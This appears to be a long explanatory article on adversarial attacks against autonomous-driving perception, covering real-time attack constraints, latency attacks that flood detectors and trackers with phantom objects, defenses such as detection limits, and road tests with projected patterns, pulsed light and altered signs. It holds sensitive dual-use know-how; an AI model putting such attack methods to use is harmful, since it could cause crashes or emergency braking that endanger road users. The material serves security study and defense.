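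after the camera took the image. With a latency of 200 milliseconds and ten actions 50 milliseconds apart, that is 650 milliseconds, or 19.5 meters at 30 meters per second. The car still receives a command every 50 milliseconds, so its command rate gives no sign of how old the information is.

*VLALagBench* (2026) studies this delay in robot arms. At 20 actions a second, a latency of 100 milliseconds lasts two simulation steps, during which the robot either holds still or continues with actions left over from the previous inference. The benchmark also extends the time limit to make up for the idle steps, so a slow model does not fail merely by running out of time. A robot arm can often hold still safely, but a car on a highway has to keep using old actions.

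Chunking also changes how an attack's frequency should be interpreted. Suppose a model runs once every ten steps and uses only the image from that step. An attack on every 4th step, a schedule Sahu and colleagues used, would alter either half of the images the model uses or none of them, depending on when the two schedules start. An attack on every 11th step would alter one in eleven. But each altered image the model used would influence ten actions in a row. Studies of such models should therefore report both the share of frames and the share of inferences that the attack affected.

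Some systems also use information from earlier images. SWIFT combines the current camera view with a summary of roughly the past eight seconds. The car updates this summary once a second, and the summary is between 1.0 and 1.9 seconds old when the car uses it. An altered image could therefore affect the driving for several seconds after the attack ends, so a test should continue for at least that long afterward.

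### The attacker's clock

An attacker who works on a recording can study the whole of it and change any part. During a drive, the attacker cannot observe future frames or change past ones. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, put this limit into a formula. If xₜ is the input at time t and rₜ the change that the attacker adds to it, then

rₜ = g(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ₋d₋₁)

where g is the attacker's method and d is the delay for computing and delivering the change. With a delay of two frames, the attacker has to choose the change to frame 10 from frames 1 to 7. At 20 frames a second and 30 meters per second, the car moves 4.5 meters between frame 7 and frame 10.

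Waiting therefore gives the attacker more information but leaves less of the input to change.

Gong and colleagues attacked a system that recognizes ten spoken commands in one-second clips. The attacker could add five noises, each a hundredth of a second long, and had to decide when to play them. An offline search with access to the whole clip changed the recognized word in up to 90.5% of clips. Because that search was too slow to use live, they trained a network to imitate its choices using only the sound heard so far. This live attack succeeded in up to 43.5% of clips.

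Most of the gap between the live and offline attacks seems to come from the network imitating the offline search imperfectly, rather than from not hearing the rest of the clip. On average, the live attack's noises were 0.114 seconds away from the times the search had chosen, and the network's choices were still 0.109 seconds off when it had heard the entire clip. A better-trained live attack might therefore come much closer to the offline one. Gong and colleagues also added the noise digitally, which leaves out distortion between a loudspeaker and a microphone.

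The figures do not apply to driving, but the time limit does, and it affects attackers differently. An attacker who uses a printed sign finishes all the computation before the drive. An attacker with access to the car's software can alter the current camera frame by holding it until the change is ready, but the car then receives that frame late.

*Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles* (Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris, 2023) compares two ways of altering camera images to attack simulated drones and cars. The vehicles followed a target by keeping it in the center of the image, and the attacker tried to make the detector report the target in the wrong place. One method computed a separate change for each frame, which took about a second per frame even with only 20 rounds of optimization. The other used a network trained in advance to produce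 a change in a single pass.

In three simulated settings, the trained network with a memory of earlier frames caused collisions in 76%, 36% and 74% of episodes. The per-frame method caused them in 0%, 0% and 30%, although its changes could be 16 times as strong. No collisions occurred without an attack. The methods differed in more than speed, because the trained network had also learned where to place the false target, while the researchers placed it by hand for the per-frame method.

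The high rates also depend on extensive preparation. They come from the last ten of 200 training episodes in each of five runs, so the attacker had already trained in the same setting against the same kind of victim. Yoon and colleagues also made a small real drone crash after ten minutes of training, but they don't report how many trials they ran. The threat model for such attacks should include the preparation time and the access it requires, as well as the computing time per frame.

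### An attack computed on the car itself

Nguyen and colleagues ran their attacks on the victim's own computer, where the attack and the driving software compete for the same processor. They worked with two small robot cars, but all the figures below come from the more powerful one, a Yahboom X3. The table gives the averages over ten runs per attack, each with five seconds of normal driving and then eight under attack:

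| Attack | Steering deviation | Change in processing time | Change in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – | – |
| Overwriting the steering command | 0.723 | +2.1% | −0.3% |
| FGSM | 0.272 | +23.8% | −21.1% |
| PGD | 0.419 | +3,360% | −68.5% |
| Adding noise to the camera image | 0.196 | +8.4% | −1.2% |
| Replacing the image with a synthetic one | 0.342 | +9.0% | −0.8% |
| Delaying frames | 0.067 | +1,317% | −75.4% |
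| Dropping frames | 0.083 | +25.3% | −74.8% |
| Projecting false lane lines | 0.274 | −6.5% | +4.0% |

Steering deviation is the absolute difference between the steering value during the attack and the average value in runs without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure the car's actual path or count lane departures, so we cannot tell from a deviation of 0.419 how far the car strayed.

They argue that each type of attack leaves a "fingerprint" in these measures. For example, overwriting the command changes only the steering, and dropping frames changes only the timing. PGD changes both, but part of its fingerprint depends on where the attacker computes it. A monitor that recognized PGD by its processing time could miss the same altered images if they came from another computer.

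Testers have to measure the slowdown on the target machine because it is hard to predict from the amount of arithmetic. Nguyen and colleagues estimated that PGD would need 23 times the computation of a normal pass, but processing time rose to almost 35 times its normal value. For FGSM, they estimated 2.3 times the computation, but processing time rose by only 24%. The victim's hardware also affects the slowdown. PGD's overhead was 27% lower on the Yahboom's processor than on the other car's.

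In the log entries mentioned earlier, processing a frame without an attack took about 19 milliseconds. A 35-fold increase would raise that to about 0.66 seconds, during which the car travels between 0.7 and 1.3 meters. If every frame took that long and nothing else limited the loop, the frame rate would fall by 97%. The actual drop was smaller, partly because PGD ran on only every third frame. The log entries are also 54 and 62 milliseconds apart, so something other than processing already limited the loop to about 17 frames a second, below the camera's 30.

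The slow computation may even have partly protected the car. Suppose the car holds its last command while the processor computes an attack, and the next two frames are unaltered. On these timings, a cycle of three frames would last about 0.8 seconds, and the car would follow the command from the altered image for only about 0.06 seconds. For most of the cycle, it would follow an old command from an unaltered image. An average over frames would give the altered image a third of the weight, although its command would be in force for less than a tenth of the time.

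The rows for delayed and dropped frames help separate the effect of a lower frame rate from that of altered images. Both attacks cut the frame rate by about 75%, slightly more than PGD did, but the steering deviation stayed below 0.1. This suggests that most of PGD's deviation of 0.419 came from the altered images. But the evidence is indirect, because neither attack loads the processor the way PGD does. The processing time for delayed frames also varied so much that the confidence interval for its change runs from −1,104% to +3,738%, although the paper's table marks the increase as highly significant.

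### Separating the altered image from the slowdown

A direct test would combine the two causes in all four possible ways:

| | No extra computation | Computation of the attack on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | A: normal driving | B: sham attack |
| Altered image | C: attack computed elsewhere | D: attack computed on the car |

In condition B, the car's processor computes the full PGD attack, but the software discards the result and passes on the original image. B − A is the effect of the slowdown, and C − A is the effect of the altered image. The two effects may also reinforce each other, since a slow system takes longer to correct a wrong command, and this interaction is D − B − C + A. If the car's average distance from the lane center were 2 centimeters in A, 5 in B, 20 in C and 40 in D, the slowdown alone would add 3 centimeters, the altered image alone 18, and their interaction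 another 17.

Nguyen and colleagues list sham attacks among their controls but report no results for them. A sham attack should run the real computation rather than pause the software, because a pause would reproduce the delay but not the added memory use or heat. PGD roughly doubled the program's memory use, and heavy computation heats the processor, which can slow it further.

Condition C is harder to arrange on a moving car. A second computer has to receive each frame over a wireless link, compute the change and send it back before the network needs the image. If the change arrives half a second late, it no longer fits the camera's view. A tester could use a much faster computer, a trained network like that of Yoon and colleagues, or a fixed pattern prepared in advance. The last two would be different attacks from PGD, so a tester who chose either one would need to use it in condition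 D as well.

Which condition matters most depends on the threat model. Condition D is the realistic one for malicious software that can run only on the car's own processor, and the slowdown in that condition is a real part of the attack. Condition C represents an attacker with outside hardware.

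## What if the attack targets the system's speed?

When Nguyen and colleagues ran PGD on their research car, the attack's own computation caused the slowdown. In a latency attack, the attacker instead changes an image, a laser scan or a message so that the ordinary driving software has more work to do. This requires no software on the victim's computer.

### Why some inputs take longer

A neural network of fixed size does nearly the same amount of arithmetic for an empty road as for a crowded one, but the amount of work in later steps often depends on how many objects it detects. Most detectors propose several overlapping boxes for each object, and a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. NMS discards boxes with low confidence, sorts the rest, and compares them in pairs, removing any that overlap too much with a more confident box. A hundred boxes form about 5,000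 pairs, while 20,000 boxes form about 200 million.

An attacker can slow an object detector by making its network propose thousands of objects that are not there. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) presents a single pattern that adds such phantom objects to any image while preserving the detection of the real ones. The detector may still report most of the cars and pedestrians on the road, but later than it should. A monitor that checks only whether the detector finds real objects could miss the attack.

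Trackers have a similar weakness, because they compare new detections with the tracks they already hold. According to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the work of comparing M tracks with N detections grows as M × N. Finding the best matches can take a number of steps that grows up to roughly as the cube of the larger number. False tracks also outlast the detections that started them, so the work can build up over many frames. Cars that share sensor data have to merge it, so an attacker can slow them down by sending messages.

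### How to measure a slowdown

Gu and colleagues define the amplification factor as

AF = M(x′) / median of M(x₀) over matched clean inputs x₀

Here x′ is the attacked input, and M is whatever the tester measures, such as latency, energy or the number of boxes. The clean inputs have to be run with the same model, settings, hardware and processor load as the attacked one, and on the same kind of task. If the attack alters a particular image, the tester should divide by the result for the unaltered version of that image. The tester should also choose the baseline before seeing the attacked latency. Timing the same image a hundred times measures timing noise, so it counts as only one trial of the attack.

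A small slowdown factor can do more harm than a large one. A step that slows from 4 to 20 milliseconds, a factor of 5, still meets a 30-millisecond deadline, but one that slows from 24 to 36 milliseconds, a factor of only 1.5, misses it. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the effect on the whole system and the attacker's access and effort. For missed deadlines, they prefer the difference between the attacked and clean miss rates to the ratio, because a well-designed system misses almost no deadlines without an attack, and the ratio is undefined when the clean rate is zero.

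### Why 188 times as many boxes took 2.7 times as long

In *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, Xia, Gao and Shi (2026) tested an attack called Groundswell, which puts phantom objects mainly at the top and bottom of the image, where driving scenes usually contain sky and road. The results below are for a small version of the YOLOv5 detector on an RTX 3090 desktop graphics card. Recall is the share of the originally detected objects that the detector still finds.

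| Setting | Boxes compared in NMS | NMS time | Total detection time | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 101 | 1.7 ms | 15.2 ms | 100% |
| Strongest | 19,000 | 30.7 ms | 41.4 ms | 18.1% |
| Intermediate | 17,300 | 23.8 ms | 38.4 ms | 38.2% |
| Most discreet | 13,000 | 11.6 ms | 24.0 ms | 64.3% |

At the strongest setting, the number of boxes rose 188-fold, NMS time 18-fold and total time 2.7-fold. (The paper's text gives a rise of more than 300-fold in boxes and about 250% in time, but its own table does not support either figure.)

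NMS time rose much less than the number of boxes because NMS has a fixed overhead. In *Overload*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), a different group from the Chen and colleagues who studied OpenPilot, found that this overhead dominates when there are few boxes, and that the time grows roughly with the square of their number when there are many. Most of the 1.7 milliseconds on a clean image is therefore probably overhead, and the first few thousand phantom objects add little to it. The time grows steeply at higher counts, where a 46% increase in boxes, from 13,000 to 19,000, multiplied it by 2.6.

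Total time rose less still because the attack leaves the neural network's own work unchanged. If the attacked stage takes a share f of the clean time and becomes A times slower, then, as Gu and colleagues show, the whole process becomes slower by a factor of

A_total = 1 + f · (A − 1)

NMS took 11% of the total time on clean inputs and became 18 times slower under attack, so total time should have increased by a factor of 2.9. The measured factor was slightly lower, probably because of timing noise. The time spent outside NMS should be constant, but it varies from 10.7 to 14.6 milliseconds across the rows of the table.

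Xia and colleagues adopt a limit of 30 milliseconds for perception in highly automated cars. On this graphics card, Groundswell pushed perception past that limit only at settings that hid more than 60% of the original objects. A detector that misses that much traffic is dangerous even when it runs on time, so the delay may not be the main problem. The least noticeable setting stayed within the limit, but only by less than a millisecond on an older card, the RTX 3080.

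The choice of detector mattered even more. On YOLOv8 and YOLOv11, the strongest setting brought the total to only 18.2 and 20.9 milliseconds. Xia and colleagues propose delivering the pattern with a projector or a sticker on the lens, but they tested it only on digital images.

### The same attack on different hardware

Chen and colleagues tested their attack, Overload, on YOLOv5 running on a Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and other devices. Over 1,000 images, the average time per image rose from 23 to 230 milliseconds. On three larger graphics cards, the same attack slowed processing by a factor of 3.4 to 5.6. The tenfold slowdown in the paper's abstract is therefore specific to the weakest computer in the comparison, but it is still relevant because cars and drones cannot always carry a powerful one.

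Overload is also slow to run, because the attacker has to compute a separate change for each image. A data-center graphics card took about three minutes for a batch of 16, far too long for an attack on live images. The attack also reduced the detector's accuracy score to nearly zero.

SlowTrack, a 2024 attack, targets the tracker instead. It makes phantom objects appear and disappear in different parts of the image, so the tracker accumulates false tracks. Gu and colleagues cite average slowdowns of 453.8 times for tracking and 28.4 times for camera perception as a whole. By the formula above, tracking would have taken about 6% of camera perception time without the attack. In a later test on a Jetson AGX Orin, tracking time rose from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds, a factor of only about 43. SlowTrack also damaged the output in that test, raising the average number of tracks from 20.5 to 1,677.7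 and lowering a standard tracking score from 57.19 to 1.08.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SlowPerception*, carried out this kind of attack physically by projecting patterns onto surfaces near the car. A projector covers only part of the scene, so it creates fewer phantom objects than a digital change to the whole image. They therefore concentrated on filling the tracker, and measured an average latency of 2.5 seconds across several perception systems, scenarios and computers. The attack requires complete knowledge of the detector but no knowledge of the tracker.

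*CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on cars that share sensor data by radio. Altered messages raised processing time to more than 3 seconds per frame, over 90 times normal.

| Attack | What it slows | How it arrives | Where it was measured | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | NMS | Altered images | Jetson NX | 23 to 230 ms per image |
| Groundswell | NMS | Altered images | RTX 3090 | 15.2 to 41.4 ms per image |
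| SlowTrack | Tracker | Altered images | Several camera systems | Perception 28.4 times slower on average |
| SlowPerception | NMS and tracker | Projector | Three hardware set-ups | 2.5 s average latency |
| SlowLiDAR | LiDAR detection | Altered laser scans | Six detection systems | Longer processing in all six |
| CP-FREEZER | Merging of shared data | Radio messages | Vehicle testbed | More than 90 times slower, over 3 s per frame |

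These results do not form a ranking, because each study has its own baseline, computer and attacker. A 90-fold slowdown makes a step that normally takes about 33 milliseconds last 3 seconds, but it would hardly matter for a step that takes a tenth of a millisecond.

### Do the attacks work outside the original tests?

In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025) tested four published attacks, including Overload and Phantom Sponges, under more realistic conditions. Their framework, EVADE, covered 15 YOLO models, three datasets, seven hardware platforms and three file formats for running a model on a device. According to Gu and colleagues, the attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or between larger and smaller models of the same version. The patterns designed to work on any image failed on a new dataset, even when both datasets consisted of driving scenes.

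An attacker would therefore need to know exactly which detector a car uses. This is an obstacle when the model is a company's private one, but less so for open driving software. Xia and colleagues point out that anyone can download the detectors that some of these systems use.

Monteuuis and colleagues also report success with three defenses. Gu and colleagues give these figures for the number of boxes that the detector reports after NMS:

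- Under attack, with the default limit of 300, the detector reported between 152 and 300 boxes.
- Lowering the limit to 10 reduced this to between 6 and 8, compared with 5 for clean images.
- Cleaning the image with a generative model before detection reduced it to 4 or 5.
- JPEG compression worked almost as well on YOLOv8 but left 55 boxes under Overload. On YOLOv12, it left 64 under another of the attacks.

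Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that these attacks, in their current form, "are just fantasy". The transfer results support much of this, but the defense results are weaker evidence because they give the number of boxes left after NMS, not the time taken. The limit of 10 boxes applies only after NMS finishes, so NMS could still compare 20,000 boxes and take just as long.

The conclusion about hardware is also indirect, because Monteuuis and colleagues timed NMS on artificial sets of boxes rather than timing every attack on every platform. They compared the results with latency budgets of 100 to 500 milliseconds and found that NMS on a graphics processor could not exceed these budgets with the number of boxes an attack can produce. On an ordinary processor, the time could reach 2 seconds with YOLOv5 but stayed under 500 milliseconds with YOLOv8, because YOLOv5 can pass up to 25,000 boxes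 to NMS and YOLOv8 only 8,000. The Groundswell results fit this explanation, since the attack never produced more than 7,500 boxes on the two newer detectors.

The Overload results fit less well, because the median time for an attacked image on the Jetson NX was 218 milliseconds, above the lower end of that range. The two studies may have used different NMS software or hardware, and only testing the same attack on both set-ups could settle this. EVADE also covers only one family of detectors and doesn't include attackers who adapt to the defenses. Gu and colleagues studied a different setting, where a small device sends difficult images to a cloud server, and report that adaptive attacks defeated all twelve image-processing defenses tested, including JPEG compression.

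### From a slow model to a dangerous vehicle

How much slowdown a system can tolerate depends on its slack. If the clean processing time is T and the deadline is D, Gu and colleagues calculate that an attack on one stage causes a miss only if

A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

In the Groundswell test, YOLOv5 would miss a 30-millisecond deadline if NMS became about 10 times slower, and a 100-millisecond deadline if NMS became about 51 times slower. The strongest setting made NMS 18 times slower, enough to miss the first deadline but not the second. The formula assumes that the stages run one after another. If the attacked stage runs in parallel with a slower one, the attack may have no effect.

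Queues can turn a small overrun into a long delay. Suppose a camera delivers 30 frames a second and an attack raises the processing time to 41.4 milliseconds per frame, about 8 milliseconds longer than the interval between frames. If the software processes every frame in order, then after three seconds of attack a new frame waits about 0.7 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometers an hour travels 10 meters. When the attack stops and the processing time returns to 15.2 milliseconds, the system needs another 1.3 seconds to catch up. If the software always takes the newest frame instead, no queue forms, but it drops about a fifth of the frames.

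A tracker can accumulate work even without a queue, because it keeps objects in memory after the detector loses them. A longer memory protects a car from missed detections, but it also keeps each phantom object for longer. If a tracker keeps lost objects for 60 frames and accepts up to 300 detections per frame, an attacker could in principle fill it with 18,000 tracks. A tester who chooses the memory length only to guard against missed detections may therefore make the car's processing easier to slow down.

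An attack that slows one program can delay others that share its processor or server. In the cloud example, the attack increased demand on the server by a factor of 2.16. Because the server was already close to full capacity, the slowest 1% of other users' requests took between 2.3 and 12.8 times as long. A planner that shares a graphics card with an attacked detector could be delayed in the same way, but you could not detect this by measuring only the detector's latency.

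The last step is the car's response to a late result. It may keep following its old plan or switch to a fallback, such as a controlled stop. A fallback can prevent a collision, but it also lets the attacker stop the car at will, which is itself dangerous on a highway. Timeouts also have a drawback, because they replace late results with missing ones. Gu and colleagues report that in one test of a system with several models, under the usual protections against overload, either processing speed collapsed or 96.7% of the data was lost.

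### Evidence from driving tests

In a simulation with Baidu's Apollo software, SlowTrack caused crashes in about 95% of cases, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. Ma and colleagues also used Apollo, along with a second driving system in CARLA, and report that SlowPerception affected the driving in 97% of cases on average. That figure includes stop-sign violations as well as collisions.

The earlier attacks that Ma and colleagues tested for comparison had no effect on the driving. Those attacks apparently included SlowTrack, which caused only about a ninth as much latency as SlowPerception in the physical world. SlowTrack's 95% crash rate therefore seems to depend on changing the camera image digitally.

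Crash rates also do not show how much of the harm comes from delay. SlowTrack can reduce tracking accuracy almost to zero, and a car that brakes for phantoms or loses track of real vehicles may crash even with a fast computer. To isolate the effect of delay, a tester could give the simulated car correct tracks but delay them by the latency measured under attack. A second run could supply the false tracks without the delay.

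CP-FREEZER succeeded in 100% of attempts on the vehicle testbed, but success meant a delay of more than 3 seconds, not a crash. Shared data usually supplements a car's own sensors. If the car processes its own data separately, it might lose only its view of objects hidden from those sensors, but if all the data pass through the same software, it could lose its entire view during the delay.

### What the defenses cost

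Limiting how much work the system does is the most direct defense, since the system does not have to recognize the attack. The limit has to apply before the computationally heavy step. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) is protected by a limit on the boxes that enter it, but a limit on its output protects only the tracker, and only partly, because false tracks can still build up. The SlowTrack attack remained effective with a limit of 500 detections per frame. Gu and colleagues found no study that measured NMS time under attack at different limits on the boxes entering it.

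Any such limit can remove real objects. A maximum of 10 detections may suit the everyday photographs in a standard dataset, but a busy junction can contain more than 10 cars and pedestrians. Chen and colleagues add that the right limit depends on the model and the data. They also warn that time limits need adjusting for each computer and can make the software skip the remaining images in a batch.

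Zonghua Gu, the survey's first author, developed TrackShield with three other researchers. It limits how many tracks and detections a tracker compares at each stage. They set the limits so that 99% of ordinary frames stay below them. Against SlowTrack on the Jetson AGX Orin, the limits alone reduced tracking time from 139.90 to 12.62 milliseconds. Deleting suspicious tracks as well reduced it further to 6.27 milliseconds, and the share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline fell from 100% to 0.7%.

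This protection added about 1 millisecond per frame. With no attack under way, it lowered the tracking score by 0.97 points at a cautious setting and from 57.19 to 14.70 at the most aggressive setting. TrackShield does not restore correct tracking during an attack. It also failed to contain the delay with a tracker that compares the appearance of objects, because the comparison happens before the limits apply. The comparison took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds that tracking needed under attack.

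Another option is to use a detector without NMS. *TrackFlood* (2026), by the four TrackShield researchers and a fifth colleague, found that this keeps the detector's processing time constant but leaves the tracker exposed. With a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255, a single pattern for all images slowed the whole process by a factor of 1.09 to 1.47 with one common tracker, and no frame missed a 33-millisecond deadline. With a budget of 32 levels and another tracker, the slowdown reached a factor of 13.54 and every frame missed the deadline. A limit between the detector and tracker almost eliminated the smaller slowdown, but for one detector it let through only 42% of the detections on clean images.

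Training can also make a detector less likely to propose phantom objects. *Can't Slow Me Down* (2024) trained detectors on attacked images, taking into account the target computer's capacity. This raised the speed under attack on a Jetson Orin NX from 13 to 43 frames a second. Such training often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. The study reports a better balance between speed under attack and ordinary accuracy than earlier methods, but a related approach in language models lowered accuracy by 8 to 18 percentage points. Unlike a fixed limit, training doesn't cap the number of boxes, so a new attack could still produce more than the computer can process in time.

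## What have tests on real vehicles found?

Attacks have made real vehicles stop when nothing was in the way and drive into an obstacle, but the evidence comes from mild conditions. The collision was with an inflatable car at 5 kilometers an hour. When researchers tried altered traffic signs on four commercial cars, 28 of 30 combinations had no effect. In a test on a real vehicle, the attack has to reach a working sensor and the brakes have to respond, which a simulator can only imitate. The main limit on these tests is safety, since researchers can't let a car crash at highway speed to find out whether an attack works.

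### How testers keep people safe

| Arrangement | How it works | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The vehicle's real computer drives in a simulated world | Real motion and, if the images are simulated, the attack's path to the sensor |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A real vehicle moves while a simulator supplies traffic or sensor data | The real sensors' view of anything virtual |
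| Closed track | The vehicle drives on a road without other traffic | Ordinary traffic and often high speed |
| Soft target | An inflatable or foam object stands in for a car or person | The way a real car or person reflects light, laser pulses or heat |
| Safety driver | A person takes over before a crash | What would have happened without the takeover |
| Human-driven vehicle | The software processes live data but has no control | The vehicle's response to the software |
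| Parked vehicle | The sensors and software run while the car stands still | Braking, steering and changing distance |

Testers often combine these arrangements. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues rented a private road for *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (presented in 2025) and kept other people off it. A licensed driver drove the car in the high-speed tests, and everyone the attack laser might reach wore goggles. Wang, Xie and colleagues used the roof of an empty parking structure for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They kept their altered signs out of sight of public roads, where other people's cars might have read them.

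Each precaution can affect the result. If a LiDAR barely detects a soft target, any attack would look successful, so the tester first has to show that the vehicle stops for the target without an attack. A safety driver who expects an attack may brake earlier than an ordinary driver would.

*MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that combines simulated and physical tests. Its top layer contains 23 attacks on digital inputs and 10 on physical objects. The middle layer runs the scene in the CARLA simulator, and the bottom layer passes the simulator's control commands to physical vehicles. Testers can begin with software alone, continue in a driving cockpit connected to the simulator, and then move to a real vehicle. The platform supports two small laboratory robots and production cars from Tesla, Xiaomi, XPENG and Luxeed.

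In principle, a tester could follow one attack through all these levels and find where it stops working. However, sending the vehicle a command from the simulator tests only how it carries out that command, not whether the attack would have fooled the vehicle's own cameras.

MetAdv also lets a person interrupt the driving software, and it records every takeover in the real vehicle. Liu and colleagues suggest comparing takeover frequencies to judge how robust a system is. This would require the same drivers, routes and distances with and without an attack, and the drivers should not know when an attack is under way. Even then, a takeover is only evidence that the driver was worried. Testers could replay the moment in simulation to estimate whether the car would have crashed otherwise. The paper describes the platform but reports no attack results, so it provides no evidence on how well simulated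 attacks carry over to real cars.

### Half a second of false distance

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, attacked stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing the views from two lenses. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the shift is larger for closer objects. The distance is

Z = f · B / δ

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the lenses and δ the shift in pixels. Suppose f is 700 pixels and the lenses are 12 centimeters apart. An object 20 meters away then has a shift of 4.2 pixels. If its surface has a repeating pattern, the software may match one stripe with its neighbor. An incorrect shift of 8.4 pixels would put the object only 10 meters away. With one commercial camera, the ZED2, the attack made obstacles appear up to 20 meters farther away or 12 meters closer.

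Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle in a road test, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The perception system estimated that part of the vehicle was closer than it was. Half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. The team used a real vehicle and sensors at the university's closed facility for such work.

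Bhupathiraju and colleagues also report that the attack works at up to 40 kilometers an hour in the CARLA simulator. The road test is evidence that a projected pattern can fool a real camera for long enough to trigger braking. Together, the two results make it plausible that the attack could cause emergency braking on a road at 40 kilometers an hour, a typical city speed, but the study's abstract gives no speed, distance or number of trials for the road test.

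The danger also depends on whether the car keeps braking after the half second ends. Braking at 6 m/s² for half a second would slow a car from 40 to about 29 kilometers an hour. If the software kept braking, the car would stop about 10 meters from where the braking began. Both cases count as triggered braking, but the full stop leaves a following driver much less room. Tests at a closed facility without other traffic cannot show whether that driver would have avoided a collision, so testers should at least report how much speed the car lost.

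Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. A control with ordinary stripes would therefore improve a test. If the car also brakes for a fence, the tester has found a safety fault that affects everyday driving.

### A parked car with a missing path

Many cameras take several exposures in quick succession and combine them, so that both bright and dark areas stay visible. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used pulsed light to make those exposures inconsistent. They tested the attack on eight camera systems, including a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs OpenPilot. The comma 3X was in a parked car, with the light 3 meters in front of its camera.

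With a clear view, OpenPilot displayed a green path. When the researchers added a sign, a traffic cone or a pedestrian, it displayed a red path to show that the way was blocked. Under the pulsed light, it displayed no path. In the recorded video, the area around the cone became very dark in 23 of 100 frames, while the areas around the sign and the pedestrian became brighter.

The path could have been missing because the planner had failed, or because the software had stopped relying on a bad image. Domeke and colleagues did not observe OpenPilot's internal state, and they say their test does not show that detection, planning or vehicle control failed.

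The car test also lacked a control with steady light, so an ordinary bright lamp 3 meters from the lens might have removed OpenPilot's path too. The researchers did run such controls on a home security camera. Pulsed light triggered a low-visibility response in all ten trials, while steady or irregularly flashing light triggered it in none.

A moving car also wouldn't stay 3 meters from the light. On an iPhone, the median change in brightness at 8 meters was about a fifth of the change at 2 meters. A car traveling at 30 kilometers an hour covers those 6 meters in 0.7 seconds. A test on a parked car keeps the camera where the attack is strong, so it can't show whether the effect would begin early enough or last long enough to matter on a road.

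Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) drove at up to 40 kilometers an hour in their study of thermal cameras, *The Heat is On*. They report that detectors missed up to 100% of pedestrians and that attacks created false obstacles with a success rate of up to 91%. Although the car was moving, these figures measure the detectors' output, not braking or steering. Some false obstacles persisted for minutes after the attack ended, so a tester who began a clean run too soon could record the effects of the previous attack and underestimate the difference between attacked and clean runs.

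### Altered signs and four commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using printed speed-limit signs. Later papers also tested commercial cars, but only one model each. Wang and colleagues, from the group that ran the 2023 stop-sign study, asked whether such results hold for other cars.

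The researchers borrowed or rented four recent cars from popular brands. One could recognize only stop signs, two could recognize only speed-limit signs, and one could recognize both. The researchers rebuilt three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE, the same three as in the 2023 study) and prepared each on two publicly available detectors, without access to the cars' own models. This gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. They tested each combination three times, driving the car toward the sign from about 50 meters away at 5 mph (8 km/h).

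An attack counted as successful if the dashboard failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. A stop sign has to appear on the display before the car passes it. These cars show a new speed limit only as they pass the sign, because that is where the limit starts to apply. The test did not measure braking.

Every car displayed every unaltered sign. The attacks hid the sign in all three runs for two of the 30 combinations and in no runs for the other 28, an overall success rate of 6.7%. Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign recognition. In the original papers, the attacks had an average success rate of 51.6% on models other than the ones used to prepare them. One of the two successful attacks was RP2, whose original success rate on such models was only 18.9%. A commercial system can therefore be more vulnerable than an academic one to a particular attack, even though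 most attacks fail on it.

Three runs per combination are very few. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably give the same results, but an attack that fails three times in a row could still succeed more than half the time. The team stopped at three because three runs with each of 14 signs took more than two hours per car, and sunlight would have changed a lot during longer sessions.

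The study estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This minimum is too high because the researchers counted the sales of five possible brands to keep the cars anonymous, although they tested only four. Leaving out one brand reduces the share to between about 19% and 30%, depending on the brand. The estimate also assumes that all of a brand's models behave like the one tested.

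### How a car's memory changes the success rate

The researchers then tried to find out why so many attacks failed. They put a sign in view of a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign and its location in memory until they had passed that point, while an ordinary tracker usually drops an object within about three seconds.

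This memory makes a real sign harder to hide, because the attack fails if the car recognizes the sign even once on the approach. It also makes a false sign easier to create, since the car only has to recognize it once.

Wang and colleagues turn this into a success measure. They divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to recognize and store a sign:

m = d / (v · t)

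Here d is the distance from which the car can normally detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store the sign. If an attack succeeds in stretch j with probability fⱼ, then

chance of hiding a real sign = f₁ · f₂ · … · f_m

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m)

Suppose an attack never works in the first half of a car's approach to a sign and always works in the second half, so its average success rate is 50%. It would never hide a real sign, because the car would store the sign in the first half, but it would always create a false one. If the attack instead had a 50% chance of working in each of five stretches, it would hide a real sign 3% of the time and create a false one 97% of the time.

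Applied to measurements of printed signs, the formula greatly reduced the success rates of the hiding attacks, even on the detectors they were made for:

| Attack | Average share of frames in which the detector missed the sign | Estimated chance of hiding the sign from a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
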